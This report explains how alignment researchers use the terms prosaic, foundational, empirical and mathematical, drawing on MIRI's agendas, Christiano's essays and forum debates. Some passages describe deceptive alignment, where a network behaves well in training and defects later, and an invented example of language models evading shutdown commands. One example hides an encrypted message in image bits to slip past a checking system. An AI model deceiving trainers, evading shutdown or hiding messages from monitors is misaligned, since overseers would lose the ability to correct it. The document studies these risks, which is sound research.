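# Prosaic is not the same as empirical, nor foundational the same as mathematical: two separate distinctions in AI alignment research

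## What do "prosaic", "foundational", "empirical" and "mathematical" mean in alignment research?

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. It includes training methods that companies use on commercial products, tests for bad behaviour, and theorems about idealised reasoners that nobody has built.

Much alignment research now looks like engineering. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) says the field increasingly treats alignment as a practical problem. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences. The theory lags behind. A common definition of alignment covers an AI's goals and values as well as its behaviour, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that current research in practice deals only with behaviour, because scientists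 still largely don't know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have.

Alignment researchers describe their work as prosaic, foundational, empirical or mathematical. They tend to use these words in pairs, so that "prosaic" suggests experiments on current models and "foundational" suggests mathematics about ideal agents, although the words did not originally have these associations.

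### Prosaic alignment

In November 2016, alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked readers to suppose that somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do the intellectual work people do, without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. He called such a system prosaic AGI. *What is prosaic alignment?*, an entry on the AI safety reference site AISafety.info, describes this as the assumption that scaling current techniques far enough would be sufficient to build AGI.

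Today those techniques are large neural networks and gradient descent, a procedure that changes a network's internal numbers a little at a time so that its output scores better. They include reinforcement learning, where the score is a reward for what the system does. Together, these techniques are called the current paradigm in this report. Prosaic alignment is research on aligning advanced AI on the assumption that developers will build it within the current paradigm.

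Christiano wrote before large language models arrived, and he claimed only a "reasonable chance" (more than 10%) of prosaic AGI. He worried that nobody would know how to align it. He imagined an automated company that uses reinforcement learning to maximise its profit. The shareholders do well while they control the hardware and the reward signal, but they may lose that control once such companies become more powerful than their owners and the police. Profit is easy to measure and therefore easy to reward, but Christiano saw no way to use reinforcement learning to make a system carry out human wishes instead.

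Christiano had three main reasons for working on this case, and the most practical was that people could start at once. The alignment proposals of the time depended only weakly on details that the builders of prosaic AGI had yet to discover, such as the exact network architecture. He also put a limit on how much knowing those details would help. If each possible value of an unknown detail calls for a completely different approach, and the most likely value has probability *p*, a researcher who bets on that value has a chance *p* of doing useful work. Knowing the answer in advance would therefore multiply the expected value of the work by at most 1/*p*, which is four if *p* is a quarter. A reader objected that if a field spread its effort in proportion to the probabilities, advance knowledge would help most when an unlikely value turned out to be true. Christiano answered that he meant the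 first unit of effort, which goes to the most likely case. The limit applies to the expected value, so a researcher who bets on the wrong value could do far worse.

Christiano also guessed that an hour of alignment work would matter perhaps ten times more if AI arrived within 15 years than if it arrived later, because of diminishing returns. AI that arrives early is also more likely to be prosaic. Even if AI turned out not to be prosaic, he expected much of the work to carry over, because whatever people build will probably use many of the same techniques.

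Some researchers disagreed, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible and that the best hope was to understand intelligence much more deeply first. Christiano replied that "this problem can't be solved" is a very hard claim to defend, since it covers every possible solution. He added that if the claim is true, people need to know, because they would have to rely on coordination to prevent a catastrophe.

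That quarrel was about which kind of AI to plan for and had little to do with experiments. Christiano wrote that the leading alignment proposals were so undeveloped that researchers would need "good ideas before you even knew what experiments to run". In those years he would propose a solution, look for a deep reason why every solution of that type must fail, and then try again, a method closer to theoretical computer science than to laboratory work.

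AISafety.info adds that prosaic research is "often relatively concrete and empirical", and the "often" seems right. If future AI will resemble existing AI, a researcher can try an idea on an existing model and hope to learn something about the future one. That assumption makes experiments more useful but doesn't require them, even though "prosaic" has become a near-synonym for "empirical".

### Foundational research and agent foundations

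Foundational research starts from the suspicion that we lack some basic concepts of agency, reasoning or goals. The best-known programme of this kind is agent foundations, which MIRI announced in December 2014 under a different title. In a July 2016 update to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), MIRI explained that it had renamed the agenda to help distinguish it from another one, on advanced machine learning, which it planned to pursue in parallel.

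*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets out six research topics. Of these, people outside the programme most often associate it with decision theory, logical uncertainty and reasoning about smarter successors.

Decision theory studies which of an agent's available actions is best. This is harder than it sounds when the agent is a deterministic computer program, because the program will take exactly one action, and any question about what would happen if it took another is about something that cannot occur. One example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies of a program. With payoffs invented for illustration, each copy gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the copy that cooperated gets 0.

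Standard causal reasoning holds the other copy's move fixed. Defecting then earns 5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0, so the program defects. Its copy does the same, and each gets 1. But identical programs must make the same move here, so the only possible outcomes are 3 each and 1 each. A program that took this into account would cooperate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a general theory that handles such cases and also settles where the reasoning stops applying. For example, the theory should determine whether it still applies when the other program runs the same algorithm in a different programming language, or does the same thing only 98% of the time. They knew of no satisfactory answer.

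Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about things one could in principle work out. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes, so anyone who knew exactly how a machine worked would also know what it would do. Real reasoners have limited time, so a person can know every part of a Rube Goldberg machine and still not know which chute the ball will fall from.

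The problem of successors arises when an agent improves itself or builds something smarter. The agent has to judge the new system without being able to compute all its moves in advance, because if it could, the new system would not be smarter. In formal logic, the agent cannot establish that its successor reasons soundly by arguing that they reason the same way and that its own reasoning is sound. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system of sufficient strength cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent that relies on proofs in such a system cannot certify a successor that relies on the same one.

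Soares and Fallenstein use an experiment to explain what this work has to do with building safe machines. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell set a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by trial and selection, to make an oscillator. The resulting circuit used its board's tracks as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included only the features that seemed relevant would not have produced that solution. A system more intelligent than its makers could find stranger ones, so Soares and Fallenstein held that even extensive testing was not enough. They wanted a precise statement of the problem the system should solve and an explanation of why the system solves it. The explanation has to wait until practical systems exist, but work on the statement can begin now.

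Soares and Fallenstein compare the problem to chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued carefully that no machine could play the game. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution that searches a tree of possible moves and works backwards from the results. Nobody can build the full tree, but anyone who understands the idea knows what a practical chess program is approximating and can judge its shortcuts. In their view, nobody has yet described a comparable solution for general intelligence. Developers might well build a superintelligent system from heuristics they understand poorly, but Soares and Fallenstein thought it unlikely that anyone could then align it.

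These puzzles are only loosely connected to actual accidents. MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities* (2018) disclaims the idea that future AI systems will be "written in second-order logic", and mostly avoids linking specific research problems to specific failures. MIRI worries that developers will build powerful systems while still using the wrong basic concepts to think about agency. It calls the remedy deconfusion. LessWrong's *Deconfusion* quotes MIRI as defining this, roughly, as reaching the point where one can think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

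*We are confused about agency*, an essay by a researcher close to the programme, questions this diagnosis and puts about 65% on "confused" being the wrong description. It argues that statistics, economics, decision theory and learning theory already share powerful concepts, and that agency may be like biological life, which has common principles but works through many different mechanisms. The essay recommends picking out particular confusions that bear on safety, such as what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it. A commenter replied that the flaws in the standard theory, in which an agent maximises expected utility, are clues to a better one, but the essayist doubted that a tidy theory of limited agents exists. The question is unsettled, and the answer affects how ambitious foundational research should be.

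Soares and Fallenstein wrote that their agenda concerns problems that "almost any sufficiently advanced AI system" would face. Such research is architecture-neutral, meaning that its claims should hold for any agent or learner, however engineers build it. MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a summary page for the agenda, explains this approach by saying that little was known about the design of advanced AI systems. But the same document also includes the aim of finding an agent architecture that people could align in the first place, which points towards a new design.

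### Experiment, proof and conceptual work

"Empirical" and "mathematical" are words about evidence. They describe how a piece of research supports its claims.

In an experiment, researchers set something up and record what happens, as Galileo did when he rolled balls down a slope and timed them. A proof derives a conclusion from stated assumptions, as in Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime number. Conceptual work clarifies ideas or argues informally, with neither a proof nor an experiment. A comment under *Can we safely automate alignment research* gives an example from biology. Published figures for how fast the body reabsorbs a neurotransmitter disagree widely, and by thinking about what the existing figures measure, somebody works out that one of them rests on a false assumption.

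Carlsmith draws much the same lines in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, based on how people can check the work. He is more hopeful about handing AI systems the research that people can evaluate through "empirical feedback loops" or "formal methods" than about handing them the rest, which he calls conceptual. He uses "conceptual" broadly, and his later essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* treats philosophy as only a part of conceptual research.

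These are kinds of support, and a single project may draw on several. Each has limits that matter for alignment. An experiment covers only the systems and conditions that researchers tested. A theorem applies to anything that meets its assumptions, but its proof doesn't establish whether a real machine meets them.

Foundational research does not always involve proofs. In *Embedded Agency*, one of the programme's central texts, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call their work an "informal survey". They consider agents that are part of the world they reason about, and open by separating the engineering problem of building such a learning agent from the problem of what building one would mean. Much of this work is conceptual, though it may later lead to mathematics, as Demski and Garrabrant hope.

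Altair, in *My research agenda in agent foundations*, relies more on formal methods. He uses proofs to understand how systems behave, though he does not expect a provably safe AGI, and he says that formalising a confusion usually, but not always, clears it up for him. He runs no experiments, because at this stage he would only be doing so because scientists are supposed to. He also does not work on theorems about specific transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, but he insists that somebody should prove them. Proving them would be mathematical research on the kind of AI that prosaic alignment assumes.

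### The architecture question and the method question

The four adjectives therefore relate to two questions. The architecture question is which kind of AI system the research assumes or studies: the current paradigm, a new design, or any architecture at all. The method question is how researchers support their claims: by experiment, proof, or informal conceptual argument. "Prosaic" describes the architecture, while "empirical" and "mathematical" describe the method. "Foundational" strictly describes neither, since it names an aim, the search for missing basic concepts, although the best-known foundational programme is largely architecture-neutral.

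This report examines the claim that the answer to one question does not determine the answer to the other. Some combinations could still be much more common than others, for good reasons. The claim would be false if, for example, nobody could prove anything useful about neural networks, or if ideas about agents in general never led to a test anyone could run.

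## Why are the two distinctions so often treated as one?

The two distinctions are often treated as one partly because alignment research began very small. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (Farquhar, 2017), a guest post for the research group AI Impacts, reports that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford did almost all AI safety work in 2014. Together they spent $1.75 million that year.

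MIRI's part of this small field was heavily mathematical. MIRI (2016) described its research as largely aimed at "a deeper and more formal understanding" of smarter-than-human systems. Andrew Critch, a researcher there, wrote in *MIRI needs funding to scale with other AI safety programs* that the mathematical and technical talent at MIRI in 2015 was unlike anything he had seen elsewhere. He was appealing for money, so his praise is weak evidence of how talented the researchers were, but it does show what kind of people MIRI was hiring.

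By Farquhar's rough figures, spending on AI safety then doubled to $3.3 million in 2015 and again to perhaps $6.6 million in 2016, when more than 50 organisations had safety programmes. Industry researchers were among the newcomers. In 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", an agenda whose stated focus was "the empirical study of practical safety problems in modern machine learning systems". That phrase describes both the method, empirical study, and the architecture, modern machine learning, and it was accurate on both for their agenda.

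In *Diary of a Doomer* (2026), the AI researcher David Krueger recalls that as alignment became part of machine learning, much of the research took on a "pragmatic" flavour. People tried to solve problems in a way "rooted in the current paradigm, rather than being more fundamental". He says this work grew slowly until 2020 and then rapidly, because it took specialised skill to draw out the abilities of language models like GPT-3, and alignment methods helped. On his account, researchers took up this work mainly because it was useful, and curiosity and fear of catastrophe had little to do with it.

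A newcomer around 2021 would have met an older group who did mathematics about ideal agents and a much larger, younger group who ran experiments on neural networks, and could naturally have taken this for a single difference. But some researchers don't fit this division neatly, including Christiano, who coined "prosaic". He took his doctorate in learning theory, the mathematical study of what a learner can infer from data. He later ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team before moving to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), according to Filan (2021).

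### MIRI's machine-learning agenda of 2016

MIRI itself is also hard to place if the two distinctions are treated as one. In May 2016, MIRI (2016) announced that half its team, Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, would spend at least a year on a new question: what if techniques like those of present-day machine learning succeed in creating AGI? Christiano asked almost the same question six months later in his essay on prosaic AGI, and MIRI thanked him in the announcement for some of the initial ideas. The three researchers expected much of the work to improve their "high-level theoretical understanding" of AI that carries out limited tasks.

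The workshop slides *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) say that the agenda assumes future AI systems might be substantially similar to present-day machine-learning systems and AGI might arrive soon. The agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), sets out eight research problems. Three of them illustrate how the group worked.

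Inductive ambiguity identification is the problem of getting a system to detect when its training examples don't settle what people want. Taylor and colleagues illustrate it with an old parable in which an army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network does suspiciously well because every Soviet tank was photographed in sunshine and every American tank under cloud, so it has learned to measure brightness. A better system would detect that its training data included no American tanks in sunshine, and would request clarification.

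One framework they discuss is "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning. The learner keeps a list of rules that fit everything it has seen. It classifies a new image only if all the rules on the list give the same answer, and otherwise a person classifies it. In the simplest case, the list starts with *N* rules, exactly one of them is right, and nothing is random. Whenever a person is needed, at least two rules give different answers, so the person's answer eliminates at least one. The right rule is never eliminated, so the learner needs a person at most *N* − 1 times. It also never misclassifies an image, because any answer it gives is also the right rule's answer.

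Unlike most statistical guarantees, this one doesn't require future images to resemble past ones, but it does require the right rule to be on the list. If that rule is missing, the remaining rules may all give the same wrong answer. Taylor and colleagues also note that efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple sets of rules, such as small finite lists, and they say a future version should handle neural networks. The agenda was about machine learning, but its best guarantees applied to much simpler learners than the ones they worried about.

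Informed oversight concerns a person who has to judge a system's work. Suppose developers train a system to write novels and reward it when a reader likes the result. The system might copy an existing novel and change the wording. Even a much more intelligent reader could miss this, since plagiarism is easier to commit than to detect.

Taylor and colleagues illustrate the point with an example from cryptography. One system draws pictures of cats, and a second checks that the pictures contain no hidden messages. The first encrypts a message with a third party's public key and puts it in the lowest-order bits of the image, which would look random anyway. Without the private key, the checker has no effective way to tell the message from noise, even if it is more intelligent than the first system. Christiano suggests training the system to produce a report with each piece of work, such as a list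 of the books a story borrows from, and rewarding an informative report even when it lowers the story's score. Nobody knew what form the report should take in general, because the system might misbehave in a way its designers had not considered.

The third problem, mild optimisation, is how to build a system that doesn't try too hard. Telling the system to stop when the result is good enough doesn't guarantee this. If the instruction is to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability, the first plan the system considers might be to make as many as physically possible, which would satisfy the instruction.

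Taylor had proposed an alternative in 2015, called a quantiliser. It starts from some ordinary distribution over actions, ranks the actions by how likely they are to succeed, and picks at random from the top 1% of that distribution. This makes no action more than 100 times as likely as it was originally, so the expected harm also rises by a factor of at most 100. If an action drawn from the original distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the quantiliser's chance is at most one in 10,000. A system that always takes the top-ranked action has no such bound. It is hard to find a distribution that is safe to draw from at random and whose top 1% of actions will still accomplish the task.

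The quantiliser argument would hold for any system that could rank and sample actions, not only neural networks, so even an agenda written for machine learning includes some mathematics that doesn't depend on the architecture. The agenda also includes ideas for experiments. For mild optimisation, Taylor and colleagues suggest testing systems in environments built like classic Atari games, with bugs that a particularly clever sequence of moves could exploit.

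### Where the name "agent foundations" came from

MIRI renamed its first research agenda after starting a second. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced the second, on machine learning, in July and explained how the two differed. The new agenda was meant to help more if advanced AI came fairly soon and descended fairly directly from contemporary machine learning, while the old one was more agnostic about when and how AI would arrive. In its August strategy update, MIRI (2016) used "agent foundations" as the ordinary name for the older work.

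Rob Bensinger, who was at MIRI, later gave two reasons for the name "agent foundations". Some people, including, he thought, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, felt that it better described the kind of research MIRI did. MIRI also wanted to distinguish its original agenda from the machine-learning one. He added that "agency foundations" might have been better, because the aim was to understand the components of agency, and the first AGI systems ideally would not be agents in every sense.

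Bensinger's second reason is the most relevant to the merged labels. Both of MIRI's agendas were largely theoretical and differed mainly in the kind of AI they addressed, so a name that separated them could hardly have been distinguishing theory from experiment.

"Concrete Problems" makes the comparison more useful because it dealt with the same kind of AI as the machine-learning agenda but was much more empirical. The two agendas overlapped a good deal. Taylor and colleagues say their ambiguity problem and what Amodei's group called robustness to distributional change pose the same underlying technical challenge. They say they picked broader and less explored topics, while Amodei's group spent more time on areas where it could build on existing research. The difference they describe is not chiefly one of method. It is partly one of how mature the problems were, and immature problems are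 harder to experiment on.

### How people use the merged labels

The contrast between the two groups was already familiar by 2022, when Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, named them Engineering and Philosophy in *More Is Different for AI*. Engineering people are empirical and stay close to current systems, while Philosophy people think about the limit of very advanced systems and are comfortable with thought experiments that would be implausible for any existing one. In his experience, committed members of each camp dismissed the other. Engineers thought the philosophers were confused and ungrounded, and philosophers thought most engineering work was at best irrelevant to long-term safety.

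Steinhardt's pair combines method, the type of system and how capable the system is. Capability is separate from type, since a very advanced AI could still be a large neural network. His own view doesn't fit either camp. Machine-learning systems have changed in kind as they have grown, so he expects future ones to fail in ways that no existing system does. He concludes that anyone who takes the engineering view seriously should give real weight to thought experiments, though he thinks philosophers underrate how far experimental findings generalise. His case for thought experiments is itself conceptual work about the current paradigm.

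The meaning of "prosaic" shifts in the same way, from architecture to capability. *Stephen Fowler's Shortform* describes a move from "big brain" research to prosaic approaches. Fowler uses the term for asking how to align near-contemporary models instead of high-level questions about AGI. But prosaic alignment in Christiano's sense was about AGI from the start. In one forum exchange, a commenter claimed that if superintelligence never happens, prosaic alignment is the only kind there is. Another replied that Christiano's whole programme was about superintelligence, and that "prosaic" had never meant "dumb".

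The word "prosaic" makes the two distinctions easy to confuse, because its everyday meaning is "ordinary" and nothing in it refers to neural networks or gradient descent. Forum users have complained that any technique becomes prosaic once it stops being new, and one suggested adding a year to the term.

AISafety.info connects prosaic alignment to experiments more carefully. Its entry says that the research is often empirical "because of" its assumption about future AI. That claim is reasonable, and readers go wrong only if they forget the "often" and remember the consequence as the definition. The entry's examples include debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a person judges. Researchers can run a debate between existing models or work out on paper whether an honest debater should win.

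Christiano's recent usage is harder to interpret. In 2026 he returned to ARC as its executive director and described its approach as "the most promising single backup plan if more prosaic methods break down". ARC does theoretical research to explain how trained neural networks behave, and these are the systems that prosaic alignment assumes. In the same post, Christiano says that his 2016 picture of transformative AI describes 2026 well, and that he expects even smaller changes between now and broadly superhuman AI. ARC's work is therefore prosaic by his original definition, just like the methods it is meant to back up.

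He may only have meant "more ordinary". Elsewhere in the post he describes the same situation as one in which "existing methods" break down, which he thinks has a 20–30% chance of happening before AI becomes broadly superhuman. That supports the everyday reading, and a single phrase is weak evidence that he has redefined his own term. He has kept his assumption about architecture but says he has changed his mind about what researchers should do. He now thinks his 2016 essay put too much weight on inventing new methods and too little on scientific understanding, which he believes should be the large majority of alignment work.

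Still, a reader who already takes "prosaic" to mean "experimental" would find nothing odd in the sentence about backup plans and would conclude that ARC had given up on prosaic alignment.

### Why the correlation is real

People merge the two distinctions because prosaic work does tend to be empirical and foundational work mathematical, mainly because nobody can run an experiment on a machine that doesn't exist. In *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, an early version of their 2014 document, Soares and Fallenstein wrote that without working designs for smarter-than-human systems it was "difficult if not impossible" to begin most of the work of aligning them. They therefore chose problems that didn't depend on a particular architecture, which was always likely to lead them to theory. Somebody who expects AGI to be a larger version of an existing network can experiment on that network now.

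Beliefs about which systems people could ever align also encourage treating the two distinctions as one. MIRI's pessimism about prosaic AGI is an example. *MIRI update and fundraising case* (2016) describes the designs that people could align as a small target in an enormous space. On that view, researchers find the target through theory, and experiments on ordinary networks mostly teach them about designs they will have to abandon. Someone less pessimistic about ordinary networks has more reason to study them directly.

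Skills and colleagues reinforce the pattern. A group of mathematicians tends to notice problems that suit mathematicians and to hire people who can help. In announcing the machine-learning agenda, Taylor wrote that its theory was better suited to collaboration with machine-learning researchers than MIRI's work on logical uncertainty or game theory, because the connection to their field was more obvious. Krueger describes a time when students wanted to work on alignment and their professors told them it was a waste of time. That changed for the sort of alignment research that made language models work better, because it had commercial value.

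Where researchers publish probably matters too, though the evidence is thinner. MIRI planned to publish its 2014 overview in an anthology about the technological singularity, where few people who train neural networks would see it. Researchers who need papers at machine-learning conferences have a reason to choose questions that reviewers there recognise, and reviewers can easily recognise an experiment on a well-known model.

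These causes explain quite well why research on unbuilt systems contains few experiments, but they are much weaker reasons for research on existing systems to contain only experiments. Researchers who can run a network can also prove theorems about it or argue about it informally. One would therefore expect most exceptions to be in prosaic research.

### What one can infer from the pattern

Suppose, for example, that 80 out of 100 research projects assume the current paradigm, and 72 of those 80 are experimental. The other 20 assume something else, and two of them are experimental.

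| | Experimental | Not experimental | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current paradigm | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Anything else | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

Someone who knows only that a project is prosaic, in Christiano's original sense, can guess that it is experimental and be right 90% of the time. That is a sensible shortcut for anyone with a long list of projects and no time to read about them. Guessing that a theoretical project is not about today's kind of AI is less reliable. Eight of the 26 projects that are not experimental assume the current paradigm, so that guess is wrong almost a third of the time. The correlation is the same in both cases, but the error rates differ because so many of the projects are prosaic.

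Even the better guess, that a prosaic project is experimental, can turn out to be wrong. A funder who makes this guess and then reads that the project consists of proofs can correct the record. But if the funder has defined "prosaic" to mean "experimental", they will conclude that the project isn't prosaic and wrongly file it with research on ideal agents. The guess may also become less reliable over time. If somebody builds a small working example of a new design, people can experiment on it, which weakens one of the main causes of the correlation between prosaic and experimental work.

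## How can a piece of research be placed on the two questions separately?

A funder could avoid that mistake by recording the kind of AI and the kind of evidence separately. Rob Bensinger proposed something similar in 2021, in the comments on a post that divided alignment research differently.

### The exchange between Shimi, Bensinger and Byrnes

In *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, alignment researcher Adam Shimi (adamShimi, 2021) divided the field into conceptual and applied research. Conceptual research clarifies ideas such as deception or power-seeking and looks for solutions to the problems it uncovers. Applied research tests such ideas by experiment and adapts existing fields, such as reinforcement learning, to alignment.

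Shimi was frustrated at having to keep defending conceptual research. He had suggested a journal or conference for alignment, and another researcher, Ryan Carey, had answered that machine-learning conferences were accepting more and more safety papers. Carey admitted that work like "Logical Inductors" or "AI safety via debate" was still very hard to publish. Shimi pointed out that both papers were conceptual by his definition, so the conferences had become more open only to applied research.

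"Logical Inductors" is mathematics about logical uncertainty that doesn't assume a particular AI architecture, while debate is one of AISafety.info's examples of prosaic alignment. Shimi could group them together because neither is mainly an experiment, so his division is mostly about method. But when he explained why applied research had grown so much faster, he cited its experiments and also its place within machine learning, which concerns the type of AI.

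Bensinger wasn't sure where MIRI's work belonged. He would normally have called it conceptual "because our work is so far away from prosaic alignment", which uses a fact about architecture to choose a label for method. But in 2017 MIRI had also started software experiments on ideas outside the machine-learning paradigm, and Shimi had classed experiments as applied research.

Shimi replied that he meant to sort research, not researchers, so MIRI's experiments counted as applied and the rest of its work as conceptual. He added that these experiments lacked the usual advantages of applied research, since they fell outside the accepted paradigm and would be hard to publish at the big conferences. His answer deals with Bensinger's case, but it also means that the label "applied" doesn't reliably indicate whether a conference will accept the work. That also depends on what kind of AI the experiment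 was on.

Bensinger then suggested two dimensions, "prosaic AI vs. novel AI" and "whiteboards vs. code". He put himself pretty far towards novel AI, though less far than in 2015, and said this was separate from whether the main obstacles required whiteboards or code.

Shimi thought the grid was valuable but no substitute for his own division. He took it to be about which route to aligned AGI people find most promising, while he wanted to separate types of research that differ in their methods, standards of evidence and needs as a field grows. His description of the grid fits how Bensinger had just used it, which was to place himself. But a reader can also place a paper on it, and "whiteboards vs. code" already describes a difference of method.

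Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, wondered whether the real distinction was between people who talk openly about AGI and superintelligence and people who mainly discuss existing algorithms and hope the results will scale. Shimi agreed that researchers did seem to cluster this way but thought method mattered too. As examples, he classified Byrnes's post "Thoughts on safety in predictive learning" as conceptual, although much of it is about existing algorithms, and his "Value loading in the human brain" as applied, because it adapts neuroscience to alignment.

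The line Byrnes draws may well predict who reads whose papers, but like Steinhardt's two camps, it is partly about how capable the AI is. Shimi's second example is a problem for his own scheme, because he called the post applied on the basis of the field it drew on and mentioned no experiment. Of the three proposals, only Bensinger's gives architecture and method separate dimensions.

### A grid of three by three

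Bensinger's dimensions are still too coarse, because people use whiteboards both for proofs and for informal arguments. The same comment thread contains a good reason to separate the two. Shimi said that MIRI's work had given him and people he mentored the impression that they needed very advanced mathematics to contribute to alignment at all. He thought most of the field's big insights had come from less formal thinking, and that people forget the intuition underneath a formal model because the model looks so much more like serious research. Bensinger agreed that the aim was to become less confused.

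Bensinger saw Judea Pearl's mathematical theory of causality as a success of this kind. Shimi replied that MIRI's own Scott Garrabrant had since questioned some of its assumptions. A theorem can be correct while people still have a conceptual disagreement about whether its definitions capture what they meant by "cause".

"Prosaic AI vs. novel AI" also leaves out claims that apply to any architecture, such as much of agent foundations. The grid therefore needs three rows and three columns. The table gives invented examples of the nine combinations, all about whether an AI system would let people switch it off.

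| | Experiment | Proof | Conceptual work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current paradigm | Train language models on long tasks and count how often they evade a shutdown command | Prove that a certain way of training a neural network never rewards evasion | Argue that training on long tasks would teach networks to avoid interruptions |
| Architecture-neutral | Run the same shutdown test on neural networks, hand-written planners and other agents | Prove that any agent with a certain kind of goal will avoid shutdown | Argue that being switched off would frustrate almost any goal |
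| New design | Build a small prototype with a separate shutdown module and try to switch it off | Prove that any system built to the new specification will shut down | Sketch a design and argue that it would have no reason to resist |

Some of these projects would be much harder than others, and some might be impossible.

### What to record about a paper

The architecture question can be about the kind of AI the author expects people to build, the kind the author would like them to build, or the kind the paper is about. These can all differ, as when a researcher expects companies to scale up neural networks, wishes they would switch to a more transparent design, and publishes a theorem about agents in general.

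Bensinger's comments show how easy it is to confuse the first two. He said that aligning prosaic AGI looked "super doomed" to him, which is a reason to want something else but doesn't show what he expected companies to build. Conversely, Christiano worked on prosaic AGI without being confident that anyone would build it.

The grid should record what the paper studies, because a reader can find that in the paper. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made a similar point when a commenter wanted to define alignment research by the researcher's goals. Ngo objected that he would then be unable to classify a stranger's paper without first finding out how close the author was to the AI safety community. An author's expectations and hopes may still be worth noting separately.

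A paper goes in the architecture-neutral row if its main claim is meant to hold even for a system that works on quite different principles from the one it studies. If the claim depends on training a neural network, the paper belongs in the current-paradigm row. If it depends on a design that developers would have to adopt instead, the paper belongs in the last row.

The column depends on what a critic would have to show to undermine the support for the claim. For an experiment, this might be a faulty measurement or a failed replication. For a proof, it would be a mistake in the derivation or an unstated assumption. For conceptual work, it could be a counterexample, a missed distinction or a better argument.

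Many papers contain more than one kind of support. For these, the rule is to list each main claim with its evidence and code each pair separately. A paper with a theorem about an idealised learner and an experiment on a real network then gets two entries. An equation doesn't make a claim mathematical unless the claim is derived from it, and a small demonstration doesn't make a sweeping argument an experimental finding.

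The same rule applies to a research agenda. A single label for MIRI's 2016 machine-learning agenda would hide that its quantiliser bound is architecture-neutral.

### Learned optimisation: an idea that began as an argument

One line of research shows how an idea's classification can change over the years. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked what would happen if training produced a network that pursued a goal of its own.

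"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possibilities, such as plans, for those that score well on an objective the system itself represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimiser, since it searches for a network that scores well. The network it finds usually isn't one, but it could be, for example by predicting the results of different plans and choosing among them.

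There would then be two optimisers, possibly with different objectives. Hubinger and colleagues call the trained network in this case a mesa-optimiser. They compare it to humans, whom evolution selected for passing on their genes but who often decide not to have children. The inner alignment problem is to make the network's objective match the training objective, and the outer alignment problem is to make the training objective match what the programmers want.

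Their simplest illustration is a maze. Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. An agent that wants to reach doors and an agent that wants to reach red things will earn the same reward. If the developers then put the agent in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the first kind of agent goes to a door and the second goes to a red object. The second agent can still find its way through mazes, but it uses that ability to get to the wrong place.

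Hubinger and colleagues worried most about what they call deceptive alignment. A sufficiently advanced network might understand the training objective and score well on it only so that training would not change its own objective, then behave differently once it expected the threat of modification to be over. They give arguments for and against expecting this. Many objectives fit the same training data, so a network is more likely to get stuck with a wrong one than with the right one. But looking for chances to defect takes computation, and training might favour a network that uses all its computation on the task. They describe their work as "still only speculative".

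This is conceptual work, even though it includes some mathematics. In one toy decision problem, for instance, a system that can't tell which episode it is in would do best to defect at random with a probability of about 0.61. That calculation is about an ideal decision-maker, and the claims about what training would produce rest on informal argument.

The row is less obvious. The definitions are wide enough to include evolution, and one could call the argument neutral between kinds of learner. But Hubinger and colleagues ask about machine-learning systems, and their main examples are neural networks under gradient descent, so the current paradigm fits better. Sorting the paper by institution would probably put it in the wrong row, because MIRI supported the research and Garrabrant co-wrote both this paper and *Embedded Agency*.

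### Goal misgeneralisation: experiments on game-playing agents

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained real agents in situations much like the one with the red doors. Some of the set-ups came directly from informal posts on the Alignment Forum. Hubinger had suggested one of the mazes in a 2020 post on studying inner alignment by experiment.

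The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, then tested it on levels where the coin was in a random place. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

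They call this goal misgeneralisation: the agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. Putting the coin in a random place in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment and also got the agent to pursue the coin by varying its position. Varying it within the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find the coin anywhere.

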